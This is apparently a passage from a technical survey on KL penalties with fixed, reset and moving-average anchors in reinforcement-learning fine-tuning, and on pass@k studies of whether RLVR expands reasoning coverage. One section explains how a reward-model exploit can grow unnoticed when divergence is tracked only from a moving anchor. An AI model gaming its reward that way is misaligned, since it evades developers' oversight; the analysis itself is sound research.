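If a fixed anchor holds an agent back, developers can weaken the penalty, or keep it and move the anchor. In a periodic reset, they copy the agent's current weights into the anchor, on a schedule or when training stalls. With an exponential moving average (EMA), the anchor's weights shift a small fraction of the way towards the agent's at every update, so the anchor trails the agent. A third option is to train in rounds and use the policy from each round as the anchor for the next. As Tirumala and colleagues noted, limiting each step this way does not necessarily limit where the agent ends up.

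### How short steps add up

Suppose each round of training finds the exact best policy, which then becomes the next anchor. Each round multiplies the odds again, as in Pan and colleagues' two DPO runs, so n rounds at β lead to the same policy as a single run at β/n with the original anchor.

Take a behaviour that the original model shows once in a million responses. It earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.5. With a fixed anchor, the best policy shows the behaviour about seven times in a million, however long training lasts. If the anchor moves after each round, the behaviour takes over within ten rounds:

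| Round | Probability of the behaviour | Nats from the previous anchor | Nats from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000007 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 13.8 |

The ten steps add up to about 1 nat, but the agent ends 13.8 nats from where it started. Unlike distance on a map, the KL divergence between two endpoints can exceed the sum of the steps between them. A cap of half a nat per round would permit all ten steps, while the same cap measured from the original model would hold the behaviour at about 5%.

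The calculation assumes perfect training, and moving the anchor does not make a one-in-a-million response easier to find. A developer could also have set β to 0.05 from the start and aimed for the same final policy. Any practical advantage of moving the anchor must therefore come from how training reaches that policy.

### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that the route an agent takes through training can matter a great deal. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of responses it must generate to produce a best one. A model that gives a best response a sixth of the time needs six responses on average. An agent starts with its base model's coverage, but training can change it. In coverage collapse, best responses become extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising.

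A small example shows how the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model gives an excellent response 20% of the time, a good one 70% and a useless one 10%, with rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0. The average reward is 0.865. In the idealised model of training that Sinha and colleagues use, the push on each response is its probability times its advantage. The excellent response gets a push of 0.2 × 0.135, or 0.027, and the good one gets 0.7 × 0.085, or 0.060. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the stronger push on the good response makes the excellent one slightly rarer at first. The drop is small here, and it reverses once the useless response has almost disappeared.

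Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the loss is exponential. Let ε be the acceptable gap between the agent's average reward and the maximum. For any ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model with a coverage cost of at most 6, on which training needs at least on the order of

C/(α√ε) steps, where C = exp(c/√ε)

Here α is the learning rate (at most 1/5), c is a constant factor, and C is the coverage cost the agent reaches at some point during training. The training method is REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO.

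The bound holds for a penalty of any strength towards the base model, including zero. It assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes the delay. On the same problem, 25 samples from the base model would include a best response about 99% of the time.

A fixed penalty fails to prevent the collapse because it has to be weak. The agent can finish within ε of the maximum only if β is at most on the order of ε. The penalty works like a bonus of β × log(anchor/agent) for each response that the agent has made rarer. At β = 0.01, this bonus reaches 0.1 only when the response is 22,000 times rarer than in the base model. By then the agent almost never samples the response, so the bonus hardly affects training.

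### Strong penalties with frequent resets

If the anchor moves, the penalty can be strong without limiting the final policy. Huang and colleagues call their moving-anchor method approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). It sets the anchor to the current policy, trains towards the best policy under a strong penalty, and repeats. The agent stays close to its anchor within each round, which keeps the best response common enough to learn from.

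If every round reaches its target exactly, the best response never becomes rarer, and after T rounds the gap to the maximum reward is at most

β × log(C_base)/T

where C_base is the base model's coverage cost. With β = 1 and a coverage cost of 6, a gap of 0.01 takes about 180 rounds.

Real training misses its targets, and the errors can accumulate from round to round. Huang and colleagues prove that 249 rounds are enough in this example if each one ends within a set tolerance of its target. For at least 80% of prompts, the agent then gives a best response at least half as often as the base model throughout training. But the tolerance is extremely strict, at about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats per round, and training runs commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses. The theorem does not cover such runs, though they may still work because the tolerance is a sufficient condition,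 not a necessary one.

For a simplified version of PPO with resets, Huang and colleagues also bound the total number of gradient steps, which grows roughly as 1/ε³. Without constants and logarithmic factors, this formula and the lower bound for a fixed anchor both give about a million steps at a gap of 0.01. At a gap of 0.001, the formula for resets gives about a billion steps, and the lower bound for a fixed anchor gives about 10¹⁶. The theoretical advantage of resets therefore becomes very large only when the agent has to get very close to the maximum. In a simulation on a modified version of their problem, the agent with a fixed anchor stalled on a long plateau, while one whose anchor moved every 100 steps kept improving.

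The full guarantees assume that each response is a single action with one reward (a "bandit" problem), so they do not cover the token-by-token structure of text or tasks with many rounds of interaction. They also assume, much as Foster and colleagues do, that the policy depends linearly on fixed features, and that the reward does too. The lower bound is a worst case, and Huang and colleagues did not test how often coverage collapse occurs in large language models.

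### Fixed and moving anchors over three rounds

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of anchor directly in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a small Google model, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. In each of three rounds, the model generated 30 solutions per problem, and they used a version of DPO to train it on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The anchor was either the supervised model that training started from or the model from the previous round. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

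| Anchor | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Previous round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Previous round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Previous round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

At β = 0.1, moving the anchor more than doubled the improvement on GSM8K. However, three rounds at 0.1 have roughly the same target policy as a fixed anchor with β = 0.033, so the moving anchor also had a weaker effective penalty. The last row is more informative because three rounds at 0.5 correspond to a fixed coefficient of about 0.17, which is stronger than 0.1, yet this agent still beat the one with the fixed anchor. That fits the idea that the result depends on the route training takes to the target policy. But the rule for combining rounds is only approximate for short training runs like these, and the lead is just under two standard errors on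 each test.

The smallest β gave the largest gain in the first round and smaller gains afterwards. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid loss of variety, which left the model with less useful data for later rounds. Even at β = 0.1, variety fell quickly as the anchor moved. Drawing ten of the 30 solutions from the previous round's model raised the final MATH score from 49.5 to 51.2. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models performed about equally well, because training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but had not enabled it to solve many new ones.

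### Resets in long training runs

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) uses resets to keep training going for thousands of steps. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe one such project in detail in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger one, and trained it with a modified GRPO on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following.

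The penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, but the researchers observed that it could come to dominate the loss and slow learning. Their estimate of KL may help to explain this. For each sample it calculates

r − log r − 1, where r = anchor/agent

If the agent picks a token to which it gives a probability of 0.00001 and the anchor gives 0.5, the estimate for that token is about 50,000. Even with a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty is then about 5 before averaging over tokens.

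The researchers reset the anchor when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, in some cases as KL rose suddenly. Each "hard reset" also cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients. Training went through eight runs:

| Run | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All tasks except instruction-following | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
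| 3 | Added instruction-following | Responses suddenly grew longer as the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4–5 | Penalised responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6–7 | 32 samples per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores rose again, along with response length |
| 8 | Longer context, 16 samples per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

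The change from Run 1 to Run 2 is the best evidence for resets, because the other settings stayed the same. The researchers also extended Run 1 without a reset, and its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. This is only one comparison, and clearing the optimiser state could account for some or all of the recovery. The later resets are harder to interpret because the team often changed the data, reward or number of samples as well. A fall in measured KL after a reset is not very informative, because KL is then measured from the new anchor.

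Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding over the whole project, but these gains come from the complete recipe. A successor, ProRL v2, trained for more than 3,000 steps with periodic resets. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. In their notes on the project, Hu, Liu and colleagues list resets among several remedies for sudden rises in KL and loss of randomness in the model's output.

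Resets did not keep the model improving indefinitely. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, gains shrank after thousands of ProRL steps, and the model then stagnated or got worse. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, generates more responses per prompt, which addresses exploration rather than the anchor.

Other developers also move their anchors during training. Huang and colleagues list the procedures for DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 among the methods that periodically reset the anchor. They say the squared-error objective used for Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 has a similar effect, because it measures each policy's log-ratios against the latest copy. Online DPO usually keeps its original anchor, so their theory predicts that it is vulnerable to coverage collapse.

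### Running averages

Two RLHF methods from 2024, TR-DPO and WARP, used moving-average anchors to train models on human preferences. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, adapted the idea to reasoning models and to agents that use a search engine. Their method, EMA-PG, updates the anchor's weights by the rule

anchor ← η × anchor + (1 − η) × agent

They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps. At that rate the original model still contributes half of the anchor's weights after about 690 steps, so the anchor moves slowly.

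A penalty that is too strong for the learning rate can make the agent overshoot its anchor. Zhang and Ba derive the condition for stable training:

αβλ_max < 1 + η

where α is the learning rate and λ_max measures how much the agent's output changes when its weights move in the most sensitive direction. If αβλ_max is no greater than η, the gap between agent and anchor settles without oscillating. Between η and 1 + η it oscillates before settling, and above 1 + η it grows. The derivation assumes that the agent stays close to its anchor and that the gradient and sensitivities change slowly.

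The same equations show how a moving anchor alters the effect of the penalty. Suppose the reward steadily pushes the weights in one direction with sensitivity λ. With a fixed anchor, the agent stops where the penalty balances the push. With a moving average, the agent settles at a constant distance ahead of the anchor and both keep going. Relative to training without a penalty, the agent's speed is

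(1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ)

At η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, it moves at half speed. With a fixed anchor, η is 1 and the long-run speed is zero.

For mathematics, Zhang and Ba trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that NVIDIA used. EMA-PG scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and pass@16 also improved. Zhang and Ba attribute these gains to the moving anchor in their experimental section, but to both the anchor and a new way of estimating KL in their abstract, so the contribution of each is unclear.

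The search experiments separate the effects of the two changes. Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, learned to answer questions using a search engine. GRPO's usual KL estimator uses only the token the agent sampled. The new "top-k" estimator calculates KL exactly over the k most likely tokens and adds a sampled estimate for the rest. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average of seven tests |
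|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Moving anchor, usual estimator | 34.5 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Moving anchor, top-k reverse KL | 36.0 | 32.5 | 36.4 |
| Moving anchor, top-k reverse KL with extra randomness | 45.6 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Moving anchor, top-k forward KL | 45.8 | 40.5 | 42.3 |

The moving anchor alone accounted for about a third of the average gain and for almost none of the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the improvement came from estimating KL more precisely in the forward direction, or from combining the reverse estimate with a term that shifts probability towards less likely tokens. With the new estimator, the recommended moving average also beat a fixed anchor.

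Zhang and Ba also point out that GRPO's usual estimator gives the correct average value for reverse KL but has the gradients of forward KL. Many runs that developers describe as using reverse KL may therefore train the agent more as forward KL would. The choice of direction probably does not explain the jump from 34.8% to 42.3% in the table, since both methods have forward KL gradients. The more precise estimate is a likelier cause.

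In the same experiment, WARP averaged 10.6% despite its moving anchor. WARP adds the penalty for the whole response to the reward, which penalises each token for all the divergence that follows it. Zhang and Ba argue that this works poorly for long reasoning and that the penalty should apply to each token separately. The benefit of a moving anchor therefore seems to depend on how training applies the penalty.

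### Removing or replacing the penalty

Some developers avoid the choice of anchor by removing the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 open recipe for training reasoning models, made this approach popular. Supporters argue that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so the penalty only hinders learning. DAPO still uses clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability relative to the policy that generated the data. It sets a looser limit on increases than on decreases so that rare tokens can become common more quickly.

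Clipping also compares the agent with a recent copy of itself, but Huang and colleagues argue that it complements a KL penalty rather than replacing it. The penalty determines each round's target policy, while clipping mainly prevents a few responses with extreme probability ratios from dominating the update.

Experiments on small models give mixed support for removing the penalty. In *Scaling Up RL*, the output of ordinary GRPO without a penalty quickly lost its randomness. A penalty coefficient of 0.0001 helped, but so did DAPO's looser clipping, and the final recipe combined them. The researchers suggest that removing the penalty suits base models better than models that can already reason well. Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights.

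In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) replace the penalty with corrections. They show each of the agent's responses to the original model and ask it to repeat a good response exactly or fix a faulty one with as few changes as possible. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the agent also trains to imitate it. The target therefore stays close to the agent's current behavior, and good responses incur almost no penalty.

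They compared this method with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on chat and coding tasks. Reward levelled off under the fixed penalty and collapsed with no constraint. With the refiner, both reward and divergence from the original model kept rising. But the researchers had raised the learning rate until training with the fixed penalty began to collapse, then tuned β to stabilise it. The comparison therefore tests the methods under difficult conditions and doesn't show how a fixed penalty performs at its best.

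In a separate coding test, the refiner raised a small Qwen model's average score from 25.2% to 33.0%, compared with 29.3% for DAPO. The settings for this version of DAPO list a KL coefficient of 0.01, so it still had a KL penalty. Training with the refiner took 48% longer and gave the agent corrected answers that DAPO did not provide. Some of the gain may come from these corrections rather than from removing the fixed anchor.

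### What a moving anchor no longer protects

A fixed anchor also preserves abilities and habits that the reward does not measure. In theory, moving the anchor does not erase them, because exact training would keep the relative odds of equally rewarded responses the same in every round.

Real training also causes accidental changes, and a moving anchor makes some of them permanent. Suppose noise shifts the agent's weights in a direction that does not affect the reward. A fixed anchor eventually pulls them all the way back. A moving-average anchor shifts towards the agent while the agent returns, so they meet partway. In Zhang and Ba's equations, the share of the shift that remains is again (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ), or half at the values used earlier. A full reset removes the pull towards the old position, so small errors can build up over many rounds.

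In the ten-round example at the start of this section, the one-in-a-million behaviour could as easily be a way of fooling the reward model as a useful skill. No single round moves the agent more than half a nat from its current anchor, so a developer who tracks only the divergence from that anchor would miss the change. Measuring divergence from the original model as well would reveal it. If a developer resets the anchor to a copy of the agent after it has learned an exploit, the penalty will then discourage the agent from unlearning it.

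Little direct evidence shows how serious these drawbacks are. Xiong and colleagues expect a fixed anchor to protect unrelated abilities better and a moving one to improve the trained task more, but they tested only mathematics. The main results of *EMA Policy Gradient* and *Scaling Up RL* also cover only the kinds of task the models trained on, so they don't measure how much the models forgot elsewhere. The repeated answers in NVIDIA's third run show that degenerate behaviour can develop after a reset, but the reset may not have caused it, because the team had also added new data and did no matching run with the original anchor.

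Most of these experiments also used rewards based on checked answers, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Xiong and colleagues suspect that moving the anchor worked well in their experiment partly because the reward was more accurate than it would be for general chat. In the summarisation experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, resets did well even with a learned reward. Adding a second penalty for moving away from a fixed reference, as in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, would restore some protection against exploiting the reward, but it would again limit how far the agent can move from that reference.

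## Before-and-after measurements of trained reasoning models

Few experiments swap the anchor. Most evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to a language model comes from sampling the model many times before and after training and comparing the problems it can solve. Since 2025, researchers have used these comparisons to argue about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. The original model is often both the starting point and the anchor, so a limit found this way isn't necessarily set by the anchor.

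### Counting problems kept, gained and lost

Two models can have the same pass@k and still solve different problems. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the original and trained models problem by problem. A problem is kept if both models produce at least one correct response, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the original does. The rest are unsolved. In one language test, a model solved 12 of 50 problems before training and 12 after, but only ten were the same.

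These labels depend on the number of samples. The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − s)^n for a success rate of s and n attempts, shows by how much:

| Success rate per attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 9.7% | 56% |

A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look unsolvable after 128 samples, and still look unsolvable 44% of the time after 8,192. A model that fails 128 times in a row could have a success rate as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 8,192 failures, that limit is about 0.04%.

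Chance also moves problems between groups. Even if training changed nothing, a second round of sampling would solve some problems that the first round missed and miss others that the first round solved. These gains and losses would be about equal on average, so a large imbalance between them is more informative than either count alone.

### Evidence for a limit

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version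 by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave a high probability to the reasoning the trained models produced. They concluded that RLVR makes good reasoning easier to sample but does not create new kinds of reasoning, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions can. Later work has repeated the basic result. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO did better than its base model with few attempts, but the base model matched or passed it as the number of attempts grew to 256.

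A model can solve a mathematics problem by a lucky guess, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by hand on the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, the counts were five of six and four of six.

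Wu and colleagues drew many more responses per problem. For most mathematics comparisons they drew 8,192, or 4,096 for models with 14 billion parameters. For other subjects they mostly drew 1,024 or 2,048, and for some logic puzzles up to 16,384. They drew only 256 for OLMo-2, the smallest model in the table.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
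| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains for every model. ProRL-v2, NVIDIA's long training run with periodic resets, lost 3.6 problems for each one it gained, and only nine of its 48 gains were in mathematics. Coverage shrank overall, but the ratio is high mainly because the starting model had already solved about three-quarters of the problems, which left far more to lose than to gain. Training lost 6.8% of the problems the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of the rest.

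Whether a trained model outperforms its starting model can depend on how many attempts each gets per problem. On a hard version of graph colouring, in which neighbouring points on a graph must have different colours, an earlier ProRL model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem, so training had made the model far more reliable without expanding the set of problems it could solve. On a version with 20 points, however, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, it led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

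Lucky guesses could account for some of the losses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right one in 8,192 attempts. ProRL's answers were much less varied after training, which would reduce the number of lucky hits even if its reasoning were no worse. Guessing is much less likely to explain the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. The earlier ProRL model gained 10 problems and lost 21 on LiveCodeBench v5, a competitive programming benchmark.

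The sampling settings may also favour the original models. Both Yue's and Wu's teams sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded the least likely next tokens, which together held 5% of the probability. A response that contains a discarded token cannot appear however many samples the researchers draw. A trained model with more concentrated probabilities might lose more alternatives this way, and looser settings could restore some of them.

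### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with the reinforcement learning method DAPO. With 256 attempts per problem, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. Most of the changes were on Minerva and OlympiadBench, where supervised fine-tuning gained 77 problems and lost 43, while DAPO gained 37 and lost 95. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% to 66.9%).

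The same starting model and dataset could therefore produce broader coverage. One likely reason is that demonstrations contain solutions the model would rarely write itself, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* for a similar result on 60 AIME problems with 640 attempts each. Their supervised model, trained on a stronger model's solutions, failed on fewer problems than the same model after further reinforcement learning. Both forms of training produced models that solved some problems the original model had failed, but failed some it had solved.

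### Learning a programming puzzle from zero

The best-known counterexample uses puzzles that no model could have seen. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They replaced the game's diagrams with a new programming language and wrote their own puzzles. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a program must accept only tapes that contain a given colour pattern.

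Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Given those 12,800 failures, its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. After training on 742 other puzzles from the same family, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward got nowhere, because every attempt failed and left nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues got round this in two stages:

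1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. The reward rose and levelled off, but fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
2. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

Each step used 768 programs, so even at a success rate of one in 10,000, a complete solution would appear about once every 13 steps, which is rare but enough for training to start from. Partial credit thus made it possible to find the solution. The lower bound on blind sampling does not cover this case, because its proof assumes that only the complete hidden response earns the high reward.

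Practice on simpler puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if it was relevant. A curriculum that included matching repeated patterns led to success on the target family, while one that included similarly difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, the model trained with partial credit learned to pass a few more tests but never wrote a complete solution.

Zero successes before training do not prove that the starting model could not solve the puzzles, and the second stage probably amplified a few rare successes. For practical purposes, though, the model gained a new ability. The abilities it learned this way did not generalize far. After training on simulations of bouncing balls, the same model could often combine two skills it had learned separately, but it almost never handled situations that needed a different kind of solution.

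### Agents that search for information

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that single-response mathematics problems are a poor test for agents. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director's name and then use it in a second search. An agent limited to one search may fail however often it tries. The paper therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction.

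They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool, using GRPO and a KL penalty towards the starting model. A second copy learned from expert demonstrations on the same questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 problems of each type, with up to five rounds per attempt:

| Problem type | Solved by original model | Solved after demonstrations | Solved after reinforcement learning | Gained / lost by reinforcement learning |
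|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On the dependent searches, the gap between the original and trained models widened with more attempts, whereas in mathematics it usually narrows. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

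The counts are too small to be strong evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Combining the two kinds of search question gives 10 to 2, and a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. The number of attempts is also small. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 more than half the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the ten gained problems. Consistent with this, Zhai and colleagues found that training mainly shifted the agent towards search strategies it already used, and that most of the improvement came from how it combined the information it found.

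The results for demonstrations also complicate the comparison between supervised fine-tuning and DAPO. On dependent searches, the model trained on demonstrations lost seven problems and gained three, so learning from outside examples evidently does not guarantee broader coverage. The number and variety of examples may matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues used a large set of mathematics problems, whereas Zhai and colleagues constructed 200 expert search sequences.

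### Choosing which problems to train on

The choice of training problems can determine whether coverage grows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds gains at 128 samples only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. This fits the results on Manufactoria, a new task on which ordinary training failed until partial credit or easier puzzles made it learnable. It also fits the small gains in mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily.

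Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* why most training steps can barely improve coverage. Developers often sample eight responses per problem. If one is correct, the model's success rate is probably around 12.5%, and at that rate it is virtually certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. So further training on that problem can improve pass@1 but not pass@256. It also concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours, which may hurt its performance on other problems.

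The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead updated the model only on problems where all eight responses had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Wrong answers scored −1, so training could presumably still push probability away from the failed responses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also raised pass@256 above the base model's by using a curriculum, while ordinary training left it slightly lower on average.

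*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is correct and does harm where the correct answer is present but less common than a wrong one. The problems it harms are also those where repeated sampling is most useful, because one attempt usually fails but several may succeed.

### Gains and losses over the course of training

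Coverage can rise and fall within a single run, but studies disagree about which happens first. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple model of training, much like the earlier example of coverage collapse. In this model, a common good response at first takes probability from a rare, better one, which becomes more likely only after the good response dominates. On this account, coverage shrinks first and may expand if training continues long enough.

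Larger experiments have mostly found the opposite order. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a run with a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Wu and colleagues tracked DAPO training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found brief net gains on Minerva and AIME 2025 that had turned into losses by step 300. On OlympiadBench, the number of lost problems grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. These runs may have been too short to reach the second stage in Yao and colleagues' model. That model also depends on a graded reward, in which one response can score higher than another that already scores well, whereas answers in mathematics are usually marked only right or wrong.

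### Choosing between existing strategies

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a theory that allows for both outcomes without assuming that the model learns any new strategies. In this theory, the model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then carries it out. Training on one problem makes the strategies that work there more likely on similar problems, whether or not they work on those.

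In their model, as the KL penalty becomes very weak, the trained policy on a new problem approaches the base model's policy restricted to the strategies that training most strongly supported. If carrying out a valid strategy always gives the right answer, the success rate is

base probability of strategies that are both supported and valid / base probability of all supported strategies

Suppose only one strategy works on a new problem, and the base model picks it 0.1% of the time. If training leaves the model with only that strategy and one other, which the base model picks 0.9% of the time, and the model still picks them in the same ratio, the success rate rises to 10%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%, although the model has learned no new strategy. If training leaves only other strategies, the success rate falls to zero.

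Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in models trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen3-14B-Base rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of programming contests.

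They also used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 of Qwen's responses to each question, before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 responses to that question. Many of these strategies may not be new, since 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time.

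The theory shows that a gain in pass@1024 isn't enough to prove that reinforcement learning has created a new strategy. It doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can do so, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

### Changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in a model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognisable. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the original model and all its checkpoints, so each feature kept the same definition throughout. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, which makes features hard to match.

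In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a short period of training on mathematics mostly strengthened features related to layout, such as arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Strengthening these features directly in the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. These scores count only correct answers in the required format. When correct answers in any format counted, the original model scored 27.5% and the trained model 30.8%. The short training had mainly taught the model to put its answers in the required format.

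In before-and-after comparisons, a strict grader can make a formatting improvement look like a new ability. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite their prompts and answer checks for the logic puzzles because the starting model often gave its answers in the wrong format.

Du and colleagues also selected 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. Because these problems were easy, the test was unlikely to find any that the original model couldn't solve. In a longer run of 2,000 further steps on the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct model, accuracy scored regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so extended training improved the model's reasoning as well as its formatting.

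### What these measurements say about anchors

If the anchor caused the loss of coverage, removing the penalty should prevent it. The clearest cases show losses both with and without one:

| Run | KL penalty | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-v2, tested by Wu and colleagues | Yes, with periodic resets | 48 gained, 175 lost |
| DAPO-32B, tested by Yue and colleagues | No | Base model overtakes it with many attempts |
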